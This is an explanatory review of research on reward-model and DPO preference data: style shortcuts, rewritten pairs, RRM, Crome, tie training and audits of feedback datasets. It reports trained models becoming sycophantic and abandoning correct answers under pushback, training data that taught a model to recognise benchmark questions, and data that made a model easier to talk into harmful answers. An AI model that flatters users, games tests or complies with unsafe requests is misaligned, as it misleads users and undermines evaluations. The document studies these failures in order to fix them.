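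Then 21 language models answered the same prompts. In English, all of them leaned toward secular-rational values and self-expression, and their answers covered only 41% of people's scores. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses contained at least one traditional response. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. A lab would then need 23 samples per prompt for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional response.

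Higher temperatures did not reliably help, presumably because a model can express the same outlook in many ways. Using more models doesn't help much either when they all share a similar outlook.

Asking for variety did help. Zhang and colleagues told a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in one output. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

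To see whether this affects training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and generated the responses in three ways. GPT-4o then picked the response in each pair that was closer to a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the smaller model expressed the value more strongly after DPO than before, where 50% means no change.

| Value to be learned | One model, sampled | 21 models, sampled | One model, asked for variety |
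|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Responses from one model prompted for variety gave better results on every value than responses sampled independently from 21 models. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the responses but does not test how people would choose among them.

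Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different responses and one default response from Llama.

### What the instruction leaves unvaried

The instruction asks only for different values, so nothing makes length, formatting or accuracy vary independently of them. They may stay roughly constant, or they may vary with the values, as when a response that appeals to faith is also warmer or longer. The default response adds another possible confound, because the model wrote it separately from the set. If default answers are both longer and more secular, a preference for longer answers will be hard to tell from a preference for secular ones. A lab could check for this by comparing the average length and formatting of the responses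 from each source.

The technique itself could be adapted to style. A lab might ask for four answers to every factual question: a short correct one, a long correct one, a short one with an error, and a long one with the same error. These make six pairs:

| Difference between the responses | Number of pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2 | Measures the pull of length |
| Correctness only | 2 | Measures attention to quality |
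| Both, with the longer answer correct | 1 | The usual pattern |
| Both, with the shorter answer correct | 1 | Exposes a reliance on length |

The last two rows are the two kinds of pair in the sixteen-cell design. Here they occur equally often for every prompt, so learning which prompts favour long answers doesn't help a model. Someone still has to check the responses, because a model asked to write a bad answer may make it bad in several ways at once, and a short answer may leave out something the user needs.

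### How to make a rewritten pair

Rewritten pairs offer closer control, because both versions come from the same response. Bharadwaj and colleagues made theirs with a protocol called RATE, developed by Reber and colleagues:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. A language model rewrites the answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and keep everything else the same.
3. The language model rewrites again to produce a plain version.
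4. The pair consists of the exaggerated version and the new plain version, without the original answer.

Step 3 is needed even though the original answer was already plain, because a language model that adds jargon may also correct the grammar, smooth the sentences or add words it tends to use. If the lab kept the original, these changes would appear only in the exaggerated version, whereas the extra rewrite puts them in both. The correction is not exact, because one version has been edited more than the other, and it works best if most of these incidental changes appear in the first rewrite.

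Bharadwaj and colleagues built 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language technology, where an answer ought to be specific. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these judgements with those of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

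Averaged over the features, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, and they chose the exaggerated versions much more often than people did. The commercial models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. With only 100 pairs per feature, the human rates have a margin of error of up to ten points, but that can't explain gaps this large.

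Disagreement is harder to interpret than a difference in rates. Suppose a model picks the exaggerated version with probability m and people do so with probability h, with no other relation between their choices. They then disagree in

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

of cases. If both rates are 50%, disagreement is 50%, even though neither side favours the feature. If both are 89.5%, the models' rate for lists, disagreement is only 19%. Reward models did agree best with people on lists, with about 15% disagreement, but much of that agreement comes from both sides nearly always choosing the list. As with the original training data, the comparison can't show whether the lists deserved to win.

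The measure also counts a majority vote for "tie" as a preference for the plain version. So when most people find the two versions equally good, a model is scored as right if it picks the plain one and wrong if it picks the exaggerated one.

### Retraining on rewritten pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither response had a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate the feature and left the preferred response unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary comparisons.

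After retraining, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell most on vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1), and slightly on length (3.4). It rose on lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and on sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because before retraining the models had chosen lists as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often.

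The added pairs are likely to overcorrect. The feature appears only in the losing response, so they teach a new shortcut in the opposite direction. The amount of added data a lab needs depends on the initial imbalance. Lists won 65.5% of the time in the original training data, so adding 310 losses for every 1,000 pairs in which only one response has a list would bring the win rate down to half. Jargon won 54.4% of the time, so 88 added losses per 1,000 such pairs would be enough. Both numbers are too high if some of the responses with these features won on merit.

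A safer method would add the feature to the preferred response in some pairs and to the rejected response in others. The feature would then not predict which response was preferred in the added data, so the model could lower its loss only by using other differences between the responses.

### Borrowed responses and edited quality

Targeted rewrites require a list of suspected features. RRM and Crome, two methods for training reward models, avoid this in different ways.

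*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds new comparisons from existing responses without editing them. For each comparison, it borrows the four responses from two other comparisons, which answer different prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs, including the original. In eight of the new pairs, one response answers the prompt and the other is off topic, and RRM labels the on-topic response as the winner. In the remaining six, both are off topic, and RRM labels them as ties.

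Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe a dataset in which the longer response wins 80% of the time. In the eight new pairs with a winner, former winners and former losers are equally common among both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the longer response wins half the time. Across all nine pairs, including the original, it wins (0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9, or 53% of the time. The ties further weaken the incentive to reward length, because a model that scores responses by length regardless of the prompt gives unequal scores to responses that should score equally.

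On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with its help also raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, from 33.5% to 52.5%. These win rates are corrected for length, so longer answers alone don't explain the improvement.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that training on the added pairs removes the influence of features that don't depend on the prompt. But a flexible network may instead learn to score on-topic responses above off-topic ones and, among on-topic responses, to score longer ones higher. This fits all the added pairs, and in the original comparisons the longer response still wins 80% of the time. RRM also does little about sycophancy, because sycophancy depends on the prompt. A response that agrees with a user's opinion about modern art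 is no longer sycophantic when it is paired with a question about taxes.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that edits quality and leaves style alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, lists the properties that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a response to make one of those properties better or worse, with as few other changes as possible. Crome pairs the result with the original and labels the better version as preferred. To teach the reward model to ignore style, Crome attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much as RRM does. It also discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly and confidently.

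The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that read both responses together.

| Training | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

For reward models that score each response separately, Crome's lead over RRM shrinks to two points on average, and RRM does better on the difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%). Part of Crome's advantage seems to come from the editing model's knowledge. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, an open model, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 for reward models that read both responses.

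RewardBench tests for shortcuts only indirectly, because it doesn't systematically reverse the relation between style and quality. reWordBench tests for them more directly by rewording prompts and responses, or adding irrelevant text, while preserving the meaning. Crome outperformed the baselines on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, although its training included none of these changes.

### An edit changes more than its target

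Srivastava and colleagues also tried editing style directly, but found it hard to do without changing quality. In one version, a language model paraphrased a response and the researchers labelled the two texts as equally good. They warn that a paraphrase can alter the content, so some of these labels would be false. In another version, they rewrote the worse response to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style, but the match was imperfect. This method also failed to correct for any feature that changed along with the content.

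Even so, both versions did better than editing only quality, with no ties. The version that matched the content scored highest on reWordBench, and the one with unrelated questions scored highest on RewardBench. A lab that cares mainly about shortcuts might therefore accept some imperfect edits.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples show how edits go wrong. The jargon example turns a nine-word sentence about blood pressure and body weight into fifteen words that few patients would understand, so length and clarity change along with vocabulary. The sycophancy example praises the user for asking about exercise, although the question expresses no opinion to agree with. It also drops the plain version's reference to research, so someone who prefers the plain version may be objecting to the flattery, the missing evidence or both.

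A few edits that change quality as well as style can make a judge appear to use a shortcut. Suppose one lengthening edit in five adds something useful. A judge who always rewards useful additions and otherwise picks at random will choose the longer version in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of pairs. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the verbose version in 60.1%. Human judgements of the same pairs help because people would also reward a useful addition, but they don't help if the people are biased toward length themselves.

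Lengthening some responses and shortening others also helps separate the effect of length from the effect of editing itself. Suppose edited responses beat their originals 60% of the time when the edit adds length and 50% of the time when it removes length. If the two effects add up, editing raises the win rate by five points and added length raises it by another five. A lab that only added length would have attributed all ten points to length.

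The editor's habits can also become a shortcut in training. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added, GPT-4o had rewritten every losing response and no winning one, so a reward model could lower its loss by recognising GPT-4o's rewrites. Crome largely avoids this because an edited response wins when the edit improved it and loses when the edit made it worse. This requires similar numbers of winning and losing edits. Crome's filter could upset that balance, so a lab that copies the method should count both again after filtering.

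### When the source of a response carries a bias

Checking the content of responses may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that comparisons with no visible sycophancy can make a model trained on them more sycophantic, depending on which models wrote the responses.

One study examined OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The developers labeled about half of its preference comparisons without judging the responses. They assumed that a large model writes better answers than a very small one, so they used Qwen3-32B to write every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B to write every rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models.

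To measure sycophancy, Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer, then objected to the correct answer in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" The table shows how often each version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer.

| Training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the published comparisons | 31.6% |
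| DPO on pairs with Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on pairs that GPT-4.1 judged | 21.1% |
| Imitating the preferred responses, without the rejected ones | 21.3% |

Qwen3-32B itself abandons 13.6% of its correct answers under this kind of pressure, while Qwen3-0.6B abandons 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models from three families, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

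The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain this. Let p₁(y) be the probability that the model behind the preferred responses writes the text y, and p₂(y) the same probability for the other model. If A and B are texts from the two models, one from each, the probability that A is the preferred one is

p₁(A) p₂(B) / (p₁(A) p₂(B) + p₂(A) p₁(B)) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where s(y) = ln(p₁(y) / p₂(y))

The source of a response and its label are completely confounded, like aim and prompt type at ρ = 1, so the score that best fits the labels measures how typical a text is of the large model compared with the small one. DPO then pushes the trained model toward whatever distinguishes the large model, which can include behaviour that none of the prompts called for.

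Blank and colleagues looked for a more ordinary explanation in the data and didn't find one. Only 4% of the comparisons had several turns. The user corrected a fact in 11 of these, and the model never gave in wrongly. A language model judged that 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one response endorsed a false belief, annotators preferred it 10.6% of the time. An analyst checking this data for sycophancy would have concluded that annotators penalize it.

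Filtering out the 60,000 comparisons that most resembled the change in behaviour also failed to reduce sycophancy. With randomly chosen subsets of the pairs from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate rose steadily with subset size, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 33.0% with 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so there is no small set of bad examples to delete.

The test covers a narrow kind of sycophancy, in which the user objects without naming another answer. When the user names a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gives in 97.5% of the time even before preference training, so the rate can hardly rise. Qwen3-0.6B resists plain objections but gives in 59% of the time when the user names a wrong answer, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B. The trained models may therefore have picked up from the Qwen models a tendency to reconsider answers more than a general tendency to please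 the user. Swapping the labels doesn't solve the problem either, because the resulting model was only 39% accurate on the full set of questions, compared with 58% for the version with the original labels. The trained models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

Blank and colleagues recommend that preferred and rejected responses come from models with similar levels of sycophancy. A lab can approximate this by having a judge select from a large pool, but the results are mixed. In OLMo 3, sycophancy still rose from 12.5% to 21.1%, possibly because larger models both win more comparisons and give in more easily. In Tülu 3, another open model whose developers used a judge and a pool, sycophancy fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during preference training. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's responses with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy rose to 27.0%.

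To match models on sycophancy, a lab must also know in advance which behaviour to measure. Drawing both responses in a pair from the same model would remove the confounding for every behaviour, though it would probably make the responses more alike. Blank and colleagues did not test this approach. A lab that needs several sources could instead select pairs so that each model's responses win about as often as they lose. Either approach requires a record of which model wrote or edited each response.

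## What do pairs of equally good responses add?

When two responses to a prompt are about equally good, developers usually discard the pair. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO, and the developers of Qwen2, another family of language models, kept only the responses that their reward model scored highest and lowest. Although a tie doesn't show what makes a response better, it does give information about which features are irrelevant. If two responses are equally good and one is twice as long, length should not affect the score. Tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses such pairs to make a model less reliant on spurious features.

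### Tossing a coin for the winner

The lab collects pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, and picks the winner of each pair at random. It can instead enter each pair twice, once with each response as the winner. It then adds these pairs to its ordinary comparisons and trains with the same loss as before.

Labeling ties at random narrows the gap between their scores on average, because a pair changes the model more when its label contradicts the model's ranking. Suppose a reward model scores the longer response in a tie two points higher, which means it gives that response an 88% probability of being preferred. If a coin flip labels the longer response as better, training widens the gap with a gradient of only 0.12. If the coin flip favors the shorter response, training narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.88. On average, training narrows the gap with a gradient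 of 0.38. At a gap of zero, the two gradients cancel, so the narrowing stops. Ties don't change the weight on quality, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the difference in that feature, and the responses don't differ in quality.

In the two-feature example used earlier, the weights were about 0.41 on quality and 0.16 on length. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data and σ² the average squared difference in length within the ties. With α = 0.75 and σ² = 1, a quarter of the data are ties, and their lengths differ as much as in ordinary pairs. The equations become

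θc + 0.6 θs = 0.5

0.6 θc + 1.33 θs = 0.4

The only change is the coefficient of θs in the second equation, which goes from 1 to 1 + (1 − α)σ²/α. The weight on length falls to about 0.10, and the weight on quality rises to 0.44, because length now gets less of the credit for good responses.

For two features with unit variance and correlation ρ, the reduction is

new θs / old θs = α(1 − ρ²) / (α(1 − ρ²) + (1 − α)σ²)

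which is 0.66 here. If half the data were ties, the weight would fall to 0.06. Keeping a quarter but choosing ties with a σ² of 5 would bring it down to 0.04, so a few ties with very different lengths can do more than many with similar lengths. For any number of features, Moya and colleagues prove an upper bound on this ratio, which is the same formula without the two (1 − ρ²) terms when the ordinary comparisons have unit variance. In the example, the bound alone would guarantee only a fall to 0.12. The proof needs an extra condition, which excludes sets of ties that strengthen the pull toward spurious features while adding resistance to it.

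Unlike balancing the pairs, ties reduce the weight that comes from annotators who favour length, because no annotator chooses their winners.

When the model measures quality poorly, the effect of adding ties depends on how they are made. In the earlier version with unbiased annotators and a noisy measure of quality, the weights were 0.20 on quality and 0.18 on length. If the ties are separately written responses, the model's estimates of their quality still differ by chance, so the coin tosses reduce the weight on quality as well as length, to 0.18 and 0.15. If each tie is a rewritten pair and the model makes the same error in measuring both versions, the weights become 0.21 and 0.13.

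### Experiments with a small network and with hotels

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on the small neural network whose accuracy on pairs with reversed correlations had stayed at about 25% however much data they added. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on those pairs rose to about 70%. The ties made little difference in small training sets and reached their full effect at around 32,000 pairs, probably because a model trained on few examples makes many errors unrelated to the shortcut.

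They also used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose the better of two hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, such as street number, building age and lobby size, were not in the formula but correlated almost perfectly with its result in the 5,000 training comparisons. For each tie, the researchers took two hotels of nearly equal value and gave one, chosen at random, the best setting of every irrelevant attribute and the other the worst.

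| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant attributes far apart | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant attributes following value | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The tie-trained models saw more data because the researchers added the ties to the full set of comparisons. But both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, and models trained on the kind with larger contrasts did ten points better on the reversed test, so extra data can't explain all of the improvement. In a separate series of runs, adding 10% ties produced about half the gain of adding 50%.

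In the middle row, accuracy is higher with reversed correlations than with none, which seems odd if the model has stopped using the irrelevant attributes. This could happen if the model still relies on them somewhat. When two hotels are close in value, the attributes in the reversed test push the model only slightly toward the wrong hotel, whereas random attributes can easily outweigh the small difference in value.

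The hotel data are synthetic, the model has only about a billion parameters, and the researchers knew which attributes were irrelevant. A test on real comparisons between chatbot answers would provide much stronger evidence.

### Why adding ties can also hurt

Chen and colleagues found that adding ties to DPO made models worse at translation and summarization. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as an ordinary comparison, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Models trained with ties performed worse than those trained without them at nearly every distance from the reference model.

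This is compatible with the hotel results because Chen and colleagues labeled the higher-scoring translation as the winner rather than choosing at random, and they tested performance on the ordinary task, where a shortcut usually helps. They also offer an explanation that would apply to random labels. If neither response is better, the ideal model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for that pair, so ties limit how much training changes the model.

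The remedy is to change the loss so that a tie is a possible outcome. In one version, the probability that a response wins is σ(d − ln 3), where d is its lead in score. Two responses with equal scores then each win 25% of the time and tie 50% of the time. Adding ties under this loss did not lower performance, and the 2025 version of the paper reports improvements over ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. A lab worried about random labels could try this, although the experiments did not test whether it reduces shortcuts.

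### Choosing which ties to use

A tie that the model already scores as equal teaches it nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya et al., October 2026) therefore first trains a model on ordinary comparisons alone and measures its score gap m on every candidate tie. It then keeps the ties with the largest gaps, whichever response scored higher, and trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary comparisons plus the selected ties.

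Under the linear theory, and if ties vary in the same ways as ordinary responses, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is the gap in points between the two responses. A tie with a gap of two points is worth about twelve ties with a gap of half a point. Another method, which needs more computation, estimates how each tie would change the whole model. It can identify ties that would reduce reliance on one spurious feature but increase reliance on another, but it did not consistently beat the simple rule.

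They used a revised hotel task and an emoji task. In the emoji task, the preferred response was always the safe one and usually contained more blue diamonds. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. The table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed.

| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
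| Emojis, Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Hotels, Qwen3 (4 billion) | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Qwen3 (4 billion) | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5% for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. The Qwen results come from a single run. On the emoji task, using the full pool of ties lowered Llama's accuracy on data with the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%.

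Selecting pairs by gap saves training time, but the lab still has to build the pool. Selection also carries a risk that these experiments could not reveal, because both responses in every tie had the same quality by construction. In a real pool, a large gap may mean that one response is better and the model scored it higher for that reason. Suppose 100 of 2,000 candidate pairs are such false ties, and all of them rank in the top 500 by gap. They would make up 20% of those 500, compared with about 5% of a random selection, and their coin-toss labels would train the model to score the two responses equally despite the difference in quality. A lab that selects by gap should therefore have people check the selected pairs again.

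### Does tie training just assume better data?

One online reader of *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, the plain-language account, objected that the method seemed somewhat like cheating, because it stops a model from learning a correlation by weakening that correlation in the data. The reply was that the method does change the data, but in an especially easy way. I think that is a fair answer for a lab planning data collection, since changing the data is the point. But the objection is right that the benefit comes from the data. The coin tosses add no information, so everything the model learns from a tie depends on someone having correctly judged that the two responses were equally good.

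The post suggests collecting ties by letting annotators declare them, or by asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality and then having people or models check the result. The two responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality. In a simulation, ties that differed slightly in quality and much more in spurious features still reduced the spurious weights. How large a difference in quality the method can tolerate is an open question.

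A declared tie can also mean that the annotator couldn't tell which response was better. If annotators can't check a drug dosage, they may call a correct and an incorrect answer equal. Picking the winner at random then teaches the model that the dosage doesn't matter. Training on ties weakens reliance on whatever differs between the responses, including differences in quality that annotators can't detect. A lab should therefore not train on every declared tie, especially for specialist questions.

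### When the judge of equality is biased

The two-feature example shows why ties can't improve a model beyond the best available check of quality. The original model gives one unit of length about as much weight as 0.38 units of quality. If the judges weigh length the same way, they will call two responses equal when the longer one is worse by about 0.38 units of quality for each extra unit of length. The model already gives those two responses equal scores, so training on the pair changes nothing.

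If the judges value a unit of length at only 0.2 units of quality, making ties a quarter of the data lowers the weight on length to 0.13 instead of 0.10. More ties would bring the model's trade-off closer to the judges', but not below it. Judges more biased than the original annotators would increase the model's reliance on length. The lab should therefore judge the ties most carefully, which is practical if they make up only a tenth of the data.

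Ties are more useful when the shortcut comes from co-occurrence, because annotators who don't favour length can also judge which pairs are equal.

### Slight preferences and pairs built against a feature

The post gives two reasons not to ask judges which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better. It takes more work, and a spurious feature is especially likely to sway such a close judgement. The worked example supports the second reason. Its annotators would pick the longer of two equally good responses about 59% of the time. If they labelled the ties themselves, the weight on length would not fall at all, whereas assigning the labels by coin toss lowers it to 0.10.

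The post also argues that slight preferences teach the model little about quality, and even less when the two responses are closer in quality. This is true but less important. Where a reliable check exists, such as a test that one program passes and another fails, a lab should use it to label the better response as the winner.

A lab can also name a feature and build pairs in which the better response lacks it, for example by pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. According to the post, these pairs reduce reliance on the feature faster than ties do, but ties nearly match them when the spurious weight is large. Given the forces calculated above, ties come that close only if the lab enters each one twice, once with each response as the winner. If the lab enters each tie once with a random label, the average force never exceeds 0.5, while the force from a pair built against the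 feature can approach 1.

Ties are arguably safer. Their effect stops once the model scores both responses equally, whereas too many pairs built against a feature can make the model biased against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining on rewritten pairs probably overcorrected for lists and sycophancy in this way.

The post's most ambitious claim is that ties can reduce reliance on features nobody has listed, as long as some tied responses differ in them. The theory supports this, but the language-model experiments varied only attributes the researchers had chosen. Features that vary together are also still a problem. If the longer response in every tie also has more lists, a model can score the two equally by rewarding length and penalizing lists, keeping both shortcuts. A lab would probably do better to separately vary the features it can name and build pairs in both directions, then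 add more varied ties for the features it has missed.

### Using ties as a test

Ties are useful even if a lab never trains on them, because any gap between the scores of two equally good responses measures how much the model relies on whatever differs between them. Moya and colleagues average the squared gap over ties held out from training. The table gives their results for Llama on the revised hotel task. The typical gap is the square root of that average.

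| Training | Average squared gap | Typical gap | Accuracy with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 27.4 | 5.2 points | 73.4% |
| 500 random ties | 5.1 | 2.3 points | 85.7% |
| 500 ties with the largest gaps | 1.4 | 1.2 points | 92.9% |
| All 2,000 ties | 0.5 | 0.7 points | 95.8% |
| All 2,000 ties, continuing from the model trained without ties | 32.8 | 5.7 points | 86.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.2 points corresponds to a 99% preference for one of two equally good hotels. A gap of 0.7 points still corresponds to a 67% preference, so even the full pool did not eliminate the shortcut.

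The last row shows why a lab should not rely on accuracy alone. When the researchers continued training an existing model instead of starting again, its accuracy rose by more than 13 points but its gap on ties grew. The same thing happened on the emoji task.

The gap is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the scale of the scores. If further training doubled every score, the gaps on ties would double even though the model would still rank the responses the same way. This may explain part of the last row, and may also help explain why Qwen had a smaller average squared gap than Llama before tie training (22.2 against 27.4) but did much worse when the correlations disappeared or reversed. Dividing the gap on ties by the gap on pairs with a clear winner would make models easier to compare.

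Squaring also hides the direction of the preference. For a specific feature such as length, a lab should subtract the shorter response's score from the longer one's and average the differences across pairs. A positive average means the model favours longer responses, and a negative average means training has overcorrected. If a lab's annotators already declare ties, it could set aside a few hundred tied pairs for this test, after checking that the responses in each pair are equally good.

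## How are shortcuts found once the data have been collected?

A score gap on tied pairs shows that a reward model relies on something besides quality, but the lab still has to find out what. If the lab planned the collection around length and formatting, it can test those two directly. It has to search the data to find features that nobody thought of.

### Finding features that nobody listed

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find shortcuts in three steps. The first is to measure how the two responses in each pair differ. A language model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one set from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that summarises a long list of numbers with a few active features, reduces the difference to 32 features, about four of which are nonzero for a typical pair.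 A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. This step uses no labels, so a lab can run it before paying any annotators.

Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a description of how the responses differ, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values.

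The last step relates each feature z to the annotators' choices, using one regression per feature:

logit P(A wins) = α + βz + γ × (difference in length)

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including Arena, which comes from a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
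|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

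The change is response A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more, holding length constant. A change of +19 points therefore means the Markdown response wins about 59.5% of the time, and −31 means a refusal wins about 34.5%.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different preferences. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 models, and these differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment had one model write several deliberately different answers, which vary in topic but are fairly constant in style. A lab would therefore learn little about formatting preferences from Community Alignment, even with many more annotators.

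The list of features is also more complete for some datasets than for others. On Arena, the features achieved 93% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%. A lab that found nothing suspicious in the HH-RLHF list would therefore still know little about what a reward model could learn from that data.

### What the coefficients leave open

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to repair the Arena data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Performance on the other questions did not measurably change.

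Reversing the labels made sense because the researchers had read examples and found that the model was right to refuse and that the winning response was often unsafe. They had no such evidence about Markdown. They acknowledge that their coefficients are correlations, and the only other property in the regression is length.

Suppose the Markdown response is better in 70% of comparisons where only one response uses Markdown, and annotators ignore formatting and pick the better response 75% of the time. The Markdown response then wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of these comparisons, a change of +20 points. This nearly matches the Arena result, so Arena's voters may like formatting for its own sake or may not care about it at all. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where a lab could most easily check quality.

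Randomised collection could show whether formatting affects raters' preferences. A lab could make a formatted and a plain version of each response, choose one at random, and ask raters to compare it with the same competing response whichever version is chosen. Because Markdown would be assigned at random, a difference in win rate would measure the effect of the formatting, along with any side effects of the editing. A lab has the resources to randomise only a few features, so it can use the search to choose them.

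### Where a feature wins

An average over the whole dataset can hide the most important pattern. If refusals win more often than they lose, the data may teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to refuse ordinary requests for advice. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, therefore tie each feature to the prompts where it wins. They take features from the internal activity of a Llama model as it reads the text, and group features that tend to occur together. For prompt group k and response feature group m, they calculate

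Δ(k, m) = average of u(m) on prompts in group k − average of u(m) on all other prompts

where u(m) is how much more strongly the preferred response shows the features than the rejected one.

One analysis of Dolci, the published training data of OLMo 3, found that the preferred responses to some physics questions were sycophantic, and that others taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from. A companion analysis grouped pairs by the content of their responses and found many comparisons that favoured complying with unsafe requests. After DPO on this data, the model was easier to talk into giving harmful answers.

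This audit tested its predictions by training a model, which few audits of preference data have done. The companion analysis accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each feature group changed during DPO, and the prompt-based analysis accounted for 58%. The lower figure is understandable, since many prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

Because of the subtraction in the formula, a feature that wins equally often on every kind of prompt gets a Δ of zero, even if it is the strongest shortcut in the dataset. A lab should therefore also look at the overall averages.

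Predicting what a model will do is also easier than finding out which feature it relies on. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how strongly each feature correlated with the training labels and with the trained reward models' choices on rewritten pairs. They warn that a model can amplify a modest pattern in the data, as the reward models seem to have done with jargon. This is consistent with the 90% figure. Features that occur together can all increase in a model's answers even if the training rewards only one of them, whereas rewritten pairs change one feature at a time.

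Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning a single formatting habit, such as bold text, but most of their methods also reduced tables, emojis and dashes. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best method produced a statistically significant reduction in only one, the invention of web links.

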